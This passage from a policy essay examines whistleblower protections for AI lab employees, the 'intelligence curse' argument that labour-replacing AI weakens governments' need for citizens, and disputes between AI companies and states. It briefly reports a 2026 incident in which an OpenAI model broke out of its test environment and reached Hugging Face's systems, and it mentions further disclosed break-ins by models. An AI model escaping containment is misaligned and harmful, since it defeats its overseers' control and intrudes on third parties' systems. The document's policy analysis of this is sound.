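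The other weak point is who can use the law. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. A court may have to decide whether that includes everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. Contractors have no protection, even though labs often hire them to test models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

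SB 53 forbids a developer to make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from taking these concerns to the listed recipients, who do not include journalists or the public (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025). A lifelong promise not to criticise a company in the press, of the kind Kokotajlo refused to make, could still be lawful under SB 53 if it left employees free to go to the authorities. The EU directive goes further, since it protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

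The penalties in California are small. A $10,000 fine is 0.002% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which a developer counts as large. The institute notes that other violations of SB 53 can carry fines of up to $1 million. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. If she wins, she can recover damages and legal fees. An injunction in her favour stays in force while the company appeals, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

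A federal law could cover every state, but it could also replace stronger state rules. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Whether it would affect whistleblowers in California would depend on its final wording.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as Grassley's bill, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This seemed a good way to get a vote because Congress treats that bill as one it must pass. The defence bill then ran into opposition to the war in Iran. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. In October the Senate's version had passed only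 in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 17 November Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill. The whistleblower amendment had therefore not become law by then, and it was unclear whether a final bill would include it.

### An employee who thinks a model could escape

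Suppose an engineer believes that a model could break out of the isolated environment where her lab tests it. The lab has broken no law, her manager has dismissed the concern, and she wants to tell the government. A similar breakout happened in 2026, when an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity evaluation exploited an unknown vulnerability, left its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

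Under California's SB 53, her protection depends first on her job. If she works on containment, she probably counts as a covered employee and can go to the Attorney General if she has reasonable cause to believe that an escape could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A warning about an intrusion into one company's servers would probably not meet that threshold. If she is a contractor, or works on an unrelated product, SB 53 does not protect a warning about the risk itself.

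She may have a way around this. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they must not make materially false statements about those risks. If her lab has promised a kind of containment it doesn't use, it has broken the law, and any employee can report that. Her protection then depends on what the company chose to promise, since a vague framework would give her less to report than a detailed one.

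SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which may be the easiest place for her to start. A covered employee can use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger. To win a retaliation claim, however, she needs reasonable cause for the belief, which is a higher standard. The institute notes that an employee could therefore use the channel as intended, have her name leak, and then find that the law did not protect her.

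She would qualify more easily under New York's law. She would not have to name a violation or estimate a death toll, and she could be a contractor. She would have to reasonably believe that the lab's practice posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and she would normally have to try to tell her employer before going to a public body. Her lab might argue that a model loose on someone else's servers threatens property, not safety. The same argument could arise in Illinois, which added similar wording to its general whistleblower law in 2025. Sayidali and colleagues seem to overlook this change when they name New York as the only state exception.

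In the European Union she would have to connect her fear to a breach, but that is easier there because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Her lab may be in breach if it has not dealt properly with the possibility of escape, and the directive covers reasonable suspicions of breaches that are very likely to occur. The directive would help a researcher in Paris much more than one in San Francisco, whose employment contract is under Californian law.

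Grassley's bill fits her case best. It would protect her if she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific, and it covers dangers to national security, which makes an autonomous cyberattack easier to report. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the same standard for decades and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. But that law covers only government employees. Federal law protects employees of private labs only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and it is unclear whether any of these would include her warning.

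### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. In the preceding weeks she had objected to a product launch she considered risky and had raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to these objections and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", an allegation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who describe the dispute, argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company will have noticed it.

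The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Raising objections is a large part of a safety executive's job, so a company that dismisses one for any reason will probably do so soon after she has objected to something. The company also has most of the emails and personnel files, so outsiders have no good way to choose between the two conflicting accounts.

Some laws deal with this by shifting the burden of proof. In California, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But this applies only to reports the law protects. Concerns about children using a lawful product fall well outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee who raised them would need reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking some other law. Her claim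 would be more plausible under the federal bill's standard. That bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force such disputes into private arbitration, where the public may never hear the evidence.

A law could go further and treat every dismissal after a complaint as retaliation. Employees who expected to be disciplined would then have a reason to complain first, and labs would find it harder to act on real misconduct. Some uncertainty about individual cases seems unavoidable, and employees have to count it among the risks of speaking out.

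### What happens to a report

Legal protection lowers c, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on what the employee says, so the engineer could report the risk properly and keep her job, and the test could still go ahead. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can receive a warning about a catastrophic risk but has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. Companies report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to make them change course. According to the Institute for Law & AI, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

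SB 53 requires large developers to tell their boards every quarter about concerns employees report internally and how the company responded, so a concern that a manager suppressed may still reach the directors. If the directors have already decided to accept the danger, the engineer who raised the concern would need support from someone the lab depends on, in addition to legal protection.

Publicity can create that support, as it did over OpenAI's exit contracts. In September 2026 a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic with a warning about existential risk, and the resignation went viral. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down, that OpenAI joined the pledge, and that leading executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. The resignation may have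 contributed, although labs were also disclosing new break-ins by their models that month. These commitments were all voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

A legal duty to contain dangerous models might help the engineer more than another whistleblower law. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). If Congress required adequate containment, she could report a violation instead of arguing about how many people an escape might kill, and officials would have a law to enforce.

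## Citizens and AI companies facing states that need less labour

Automation may eventually let an AI lab manage without most of its researchers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments could likewise come to manage without most of their citizens. In its account, governments and large companies look after people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten to vote out those in power or rebel. A government that depends on taxing work therefore gains from paying for schools, roads, reliable courts and a safety net. Educated workers are then better able to demand more.

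Suppose AI can do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. Companies would replace their staff, and governments would raise most of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI. Parents might still want human teachers, but governments would no longer get a financial return from funding schools. They might also hesitate to tax AI companies heavily to support everyone else, for fear of falling behind countries that didn't.

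Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. They model it on the resource curse, the disputed finding that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse government or poorer citizens. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger because rulers who know their oil will run out have a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need people as soldiers and officials.

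Drago and Laine argue that a government could suppress a rebellion by people who bring in no money, because AI surveillance could detect nearly every serious threat to it and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They conclude that autocracies with labour-replacing AI will succumb to the curse and that democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

A change in where governments get their money may be a warning sign. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The share from companies is worth watching, but a high figure would not by itself show that a government was neglecting its people, because Norway relies heavily on oil and is among the best-governed countries in the world.

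### The argument in the formal game

Drago and Laine don't mention Hirschman, but their argument fits the game in which a government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. Each row after the first changes one value.

| | Her exit payoff (E) | Cost of speaking (c) | Her value to the government (L) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 | She speaks and gets the benefit back |
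| The government no longer needs her work | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | She leaves, because it would ignore her |
| Surveillance makes protest dangerous | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 | She leaves without speaking |
| No other country wants her work | −0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | She stays and accepts the loss |

The argument depends mainly on the fall in L. The citizen's threat to leave is as credible as before, but the government no longer minds if she leaves. A strike fails for the same reason if machines can do the strikers' work.

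A citizen's exit payoff could fall at the same time. Drago and Laine note that countries admit immigrants mainly for their economic contribution, which would disappear if AI did the work. A citizen whose labour her own government no longer needed might then find that no other country would admit her.

If surveillance makes protest so dangerous that it lowers the citizen's payoff by 0.8, even a successful protest would leave her with only 0.2, so she takes the 0.3 from leaving. A government that needs her then ends up with 1 instead of 2, so it has hurt itself by making protest dangerous. Surveillance is more useful against people who cannot leave but might organise, whom the game cannot represent because it has only one citizen.

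It is less clear that a new source of income would by itself lower L. An oil well gives a ruler more money but leaves a carpenter's work worth as much as before, so a greedy ruler could still tax the carpenter. AI that did the carpenter's job for less would destroy the income the ruler might have taxed. In this respect the argument seems stronger for AI than for oil, provided that AI replaces most work and people don't find new ways to earn.

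### What happened when governments needed workers

If governments listen to people whose work they need, organised workers should have been good at winning democracy. Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig tested this in a 2019 article, *Who Revolts?*, by recording which social groups dominated opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements led by industrial workers or the urban middle classes brought democracy more often than other movements did, and the evidence was stronger for workers. Workers could stop production, but they also lived close together and had unions, so we can't tell how much of their success came from the value of their labour and how much from being easy to organise. People without jobs might lack both advantages.

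Governments also needed soldiers. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers shared power and notes that most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars, when rulers wanted large armies and higher taxes. The review is more doubtful about the role of factory owners, who benefited from an educated workforce but individually had little reason to support schooling, because it took decades to pay off and the gains were spread widely. There is also little sign that fear of armed citizens drove democratisation, since countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic.

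In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder put less weight on workers and more on people who can move their wealth. They cite John Freeman and Dennis Quinn's finding that unequal dictatorships open to international finance were much more likely to become democracies than unequal ones closed to it. If owners of mobile wealth mattered most, mass labour did less for democracy than Drago and Laine suppose.

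This would be little comfort to people without wealth. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments were responsive to industries that relied on advanced technology and skilled people, while preying on the general population. A government that needed only AI companies could behave similarly.

### Oil, autocracy and Norway

The idea that natural wealth harms a country is old. Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, traces it to Machiavelli, Bodin and Montesquieu, who thought such wealth made citizens lazy and short-sighted. In 2001 Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income.

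Comparisons like this can mislead, because oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800, to test whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no general resource curse, and some of their results suggested that greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

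A reanalysis of their data found that they were right about the period up to the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. A plausible reason is that governments in developing countries took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. This suggests that AI's effect on democracy depends heavily on who collects the income from it. AI companies collect it now, and governments receive only what they tax.

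Oil states also vary widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine borrow a comparison from Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2024). Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-serving autocrats. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 and most people remained very poor.

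Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states pay for welfare when they fear revolution. Oman's rulers faced a serious rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used public services to win people over. In the game's terms, they still needed the people's loyalty, though not their taxes. To see whether the pattern was general, Eibl and Hertog compared countries that had faced subversive movements with statistically matched countries that had not, separately for states with and without oil.

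Drago and Laine accept this explanation but think that such concessions are unstable and that AI would remove the fear of revolt that prompts them. Oman does not fit the claim about instability well, because child deaths there kept falling for decades after the rebellion ended. The claim about AI is more worrying, because a government confident that it could detect and defeat any revolt would not have this reason to start making concessions.

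Norway is the most hopeful case. Clark, Golder and Golder argue that resource income mainly keeps existing autocracies in place, because rulers who have it do not need to bargain with taxpayers. They argue that it need not harm a democracy whose institutions can already hold the government to account, such as Norway, Canada, Britain or the United States. Drago and Laine cite similar evidence from Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

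However, these countries still needed their people after gaining the new income. Even in Norway, about 70% of government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff the ministries, police and army. Norway's democracy has survived its oil windfall, but there is no example yet of a democracy surviving when most of its citizens have no economic value to the state.

Clark, Golder and Golder argue that a government's promises to powerful citizens are not credible if it may later stop needing those citizens. Democratic institutions are supposed to solve this by binding future governments, but whether they can depends on who enforces them. Today, a president who ignores a court ruling needs officials and soldiers to go along, and some may refuse. Drago and Laine point out that an automated army would need the cooperation of far fewer people, although they are unsure whether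 this would make coups easier overall, because software could also restrict what the army may do.

### Votes without wages

The most obvious reply to Drago and Laine is that people without wages can still vote. Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, children and people too ill to work. A politician seeking re-election may need a pensioner's vote more than a banker's taxes, so L can stay high for someone who earns nothing. If AI put most people out of work, the majority in favour of sharing its proceeds might be larger than any that exists now.

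But pensioners have political support that a permanently jobless population might lack. Workers favour pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and most pensioners have working relatives who would object if the payments stopped.

Drago and Laine agree that culture and institutions matter. They attribute the growth of government care over recent centuries to Enlightenment ideas and greater wealth as well as to incentives, and they expect AI to make societies much richer. But they think incentives tend to outweigh other influences in the long run because states compete. In one of their examples, from ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so small elites with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. The example supports the idea that rulers share power with those they need, but such changes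 took centuries, which leaves voters time to act first.

Voters in the United States have begun to act. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI and jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots before the November 2026 elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. AI companies evidently could not buy that election, but most voters still had jobs, so the result is weak evidence about a country where most don't.

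Drago and Laine propose using this remaining time in three ways. They want to avert AI catastrophes with defensive technology, such as better screening for dangerous DNA orders, so that governments have less reason to centralise control of AI. They want to diffuse AI by building tools that make people more productive and, later, by giving each person AI agents whose earnings belong to them. They also want to democratise institutions through campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and plans for a public wealth fund or a constitutional guarantee of basic needs.

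In the game, tools that help workers would keep L high for longer, and AI agents that earn money for their owners would give governments a reason to care about those owners. But companies have a strong incentive to replace workers whenever that is cheaper. Drago and Laine concede that helping people to compete will not work forever, so the political reforms would have to come while governments still need their citizens.

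### When AI companies threaten to leave

A state that needs its citizens less could come to depend more on AI companies. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an unlikely but extreme outcome in which a few companies control so much of the economy that they could stage something like a strike against a whole country by denying it access to critical software. The companies would then hold the position of the powerful citizen in the game, because they could credibly threaten to exit and the government would depend on them.

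OpenAI's attempts at this have been much weaker. In May 2023 Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act, but would "cease operating" there if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the act in 2024, having added duties for developers of general-purpose models since the first draft. OpenAI stayed, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply.

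Altman's threat to leave the EU was hard to believe because OpenAI would have given up a market of about 450 million people to competitors. Moving the company's offices would not have helped, since the act covers models offered in the EU wherever their developer is based. OpenAI seems to have achieved more by quiet lobbying. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged officials not to treat all general-purpose AI as high-risk, and the later draft did not treat it that way.

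California and OpenAI were more evenly matched. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if its attorney general blocked the company's plan to restructure its for-profit business. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. In October the attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose a revised plan. He said he had obtained commitments on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California.

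Bonta's wish for that last promise suggests that the state valued OpenAI's presence, so the possibility of exit may have helped the company. But California also won concessions, and Altman said afterwards that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. OpenAI would have struggled to leave, because many of its researchers live around San Francisco and could have joined a nearby rival instead of moving. Moving its headquarters would probably not have ended Bonta's authority over charitable assets built up in California, and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also had authority over the company. Data centres are even harder to move once built, although a company can build the next one elsewhere.

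### Anthropic and the Pentagon

States can also punish a company that refuses their terms. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's suppliers and their partners to stop all business with Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported.

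Anthropic could probably afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The contract was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic had many other buyers. Hegseth's order threatened those other sales, because companies that wanted military work might have had to stop dealing with Anthropic. In the game, the exit payoff is fixed, but here the government tried to reduce it, much as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall.

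The courts have disagreed about whether the government may do this. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that the designation before her was unlawful. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon seems to have still wanted what Anthropic could provide.

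The Pentagon had also designated the company under a separate rule, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority held that officials reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

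The majority's reasoning could matter well beyond this dispute, because an AI company's leverage over a government comes partly from deciding what its models will and won't do, and the court accepted that control as a reason to exclude Anthropic. CCIA, a technology trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

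Competition also weakened Anthropic's position. The Pentagon had signed agreements with several rival companies by May, so it could replace Claude with some difficulty. This would be much harder if one company were far ahead of the rest, or if all the leading companies refused the same uses.

Even then, the government could take control of a company instead of giving way to it. Carvalho notes that states nationalised or directed factories during major wars, and expects security concerns to draw the largest AI companies into partnership with the state. Citizens might gain little from such a takeover, because the government would then control the technology that had reduced its need for them.
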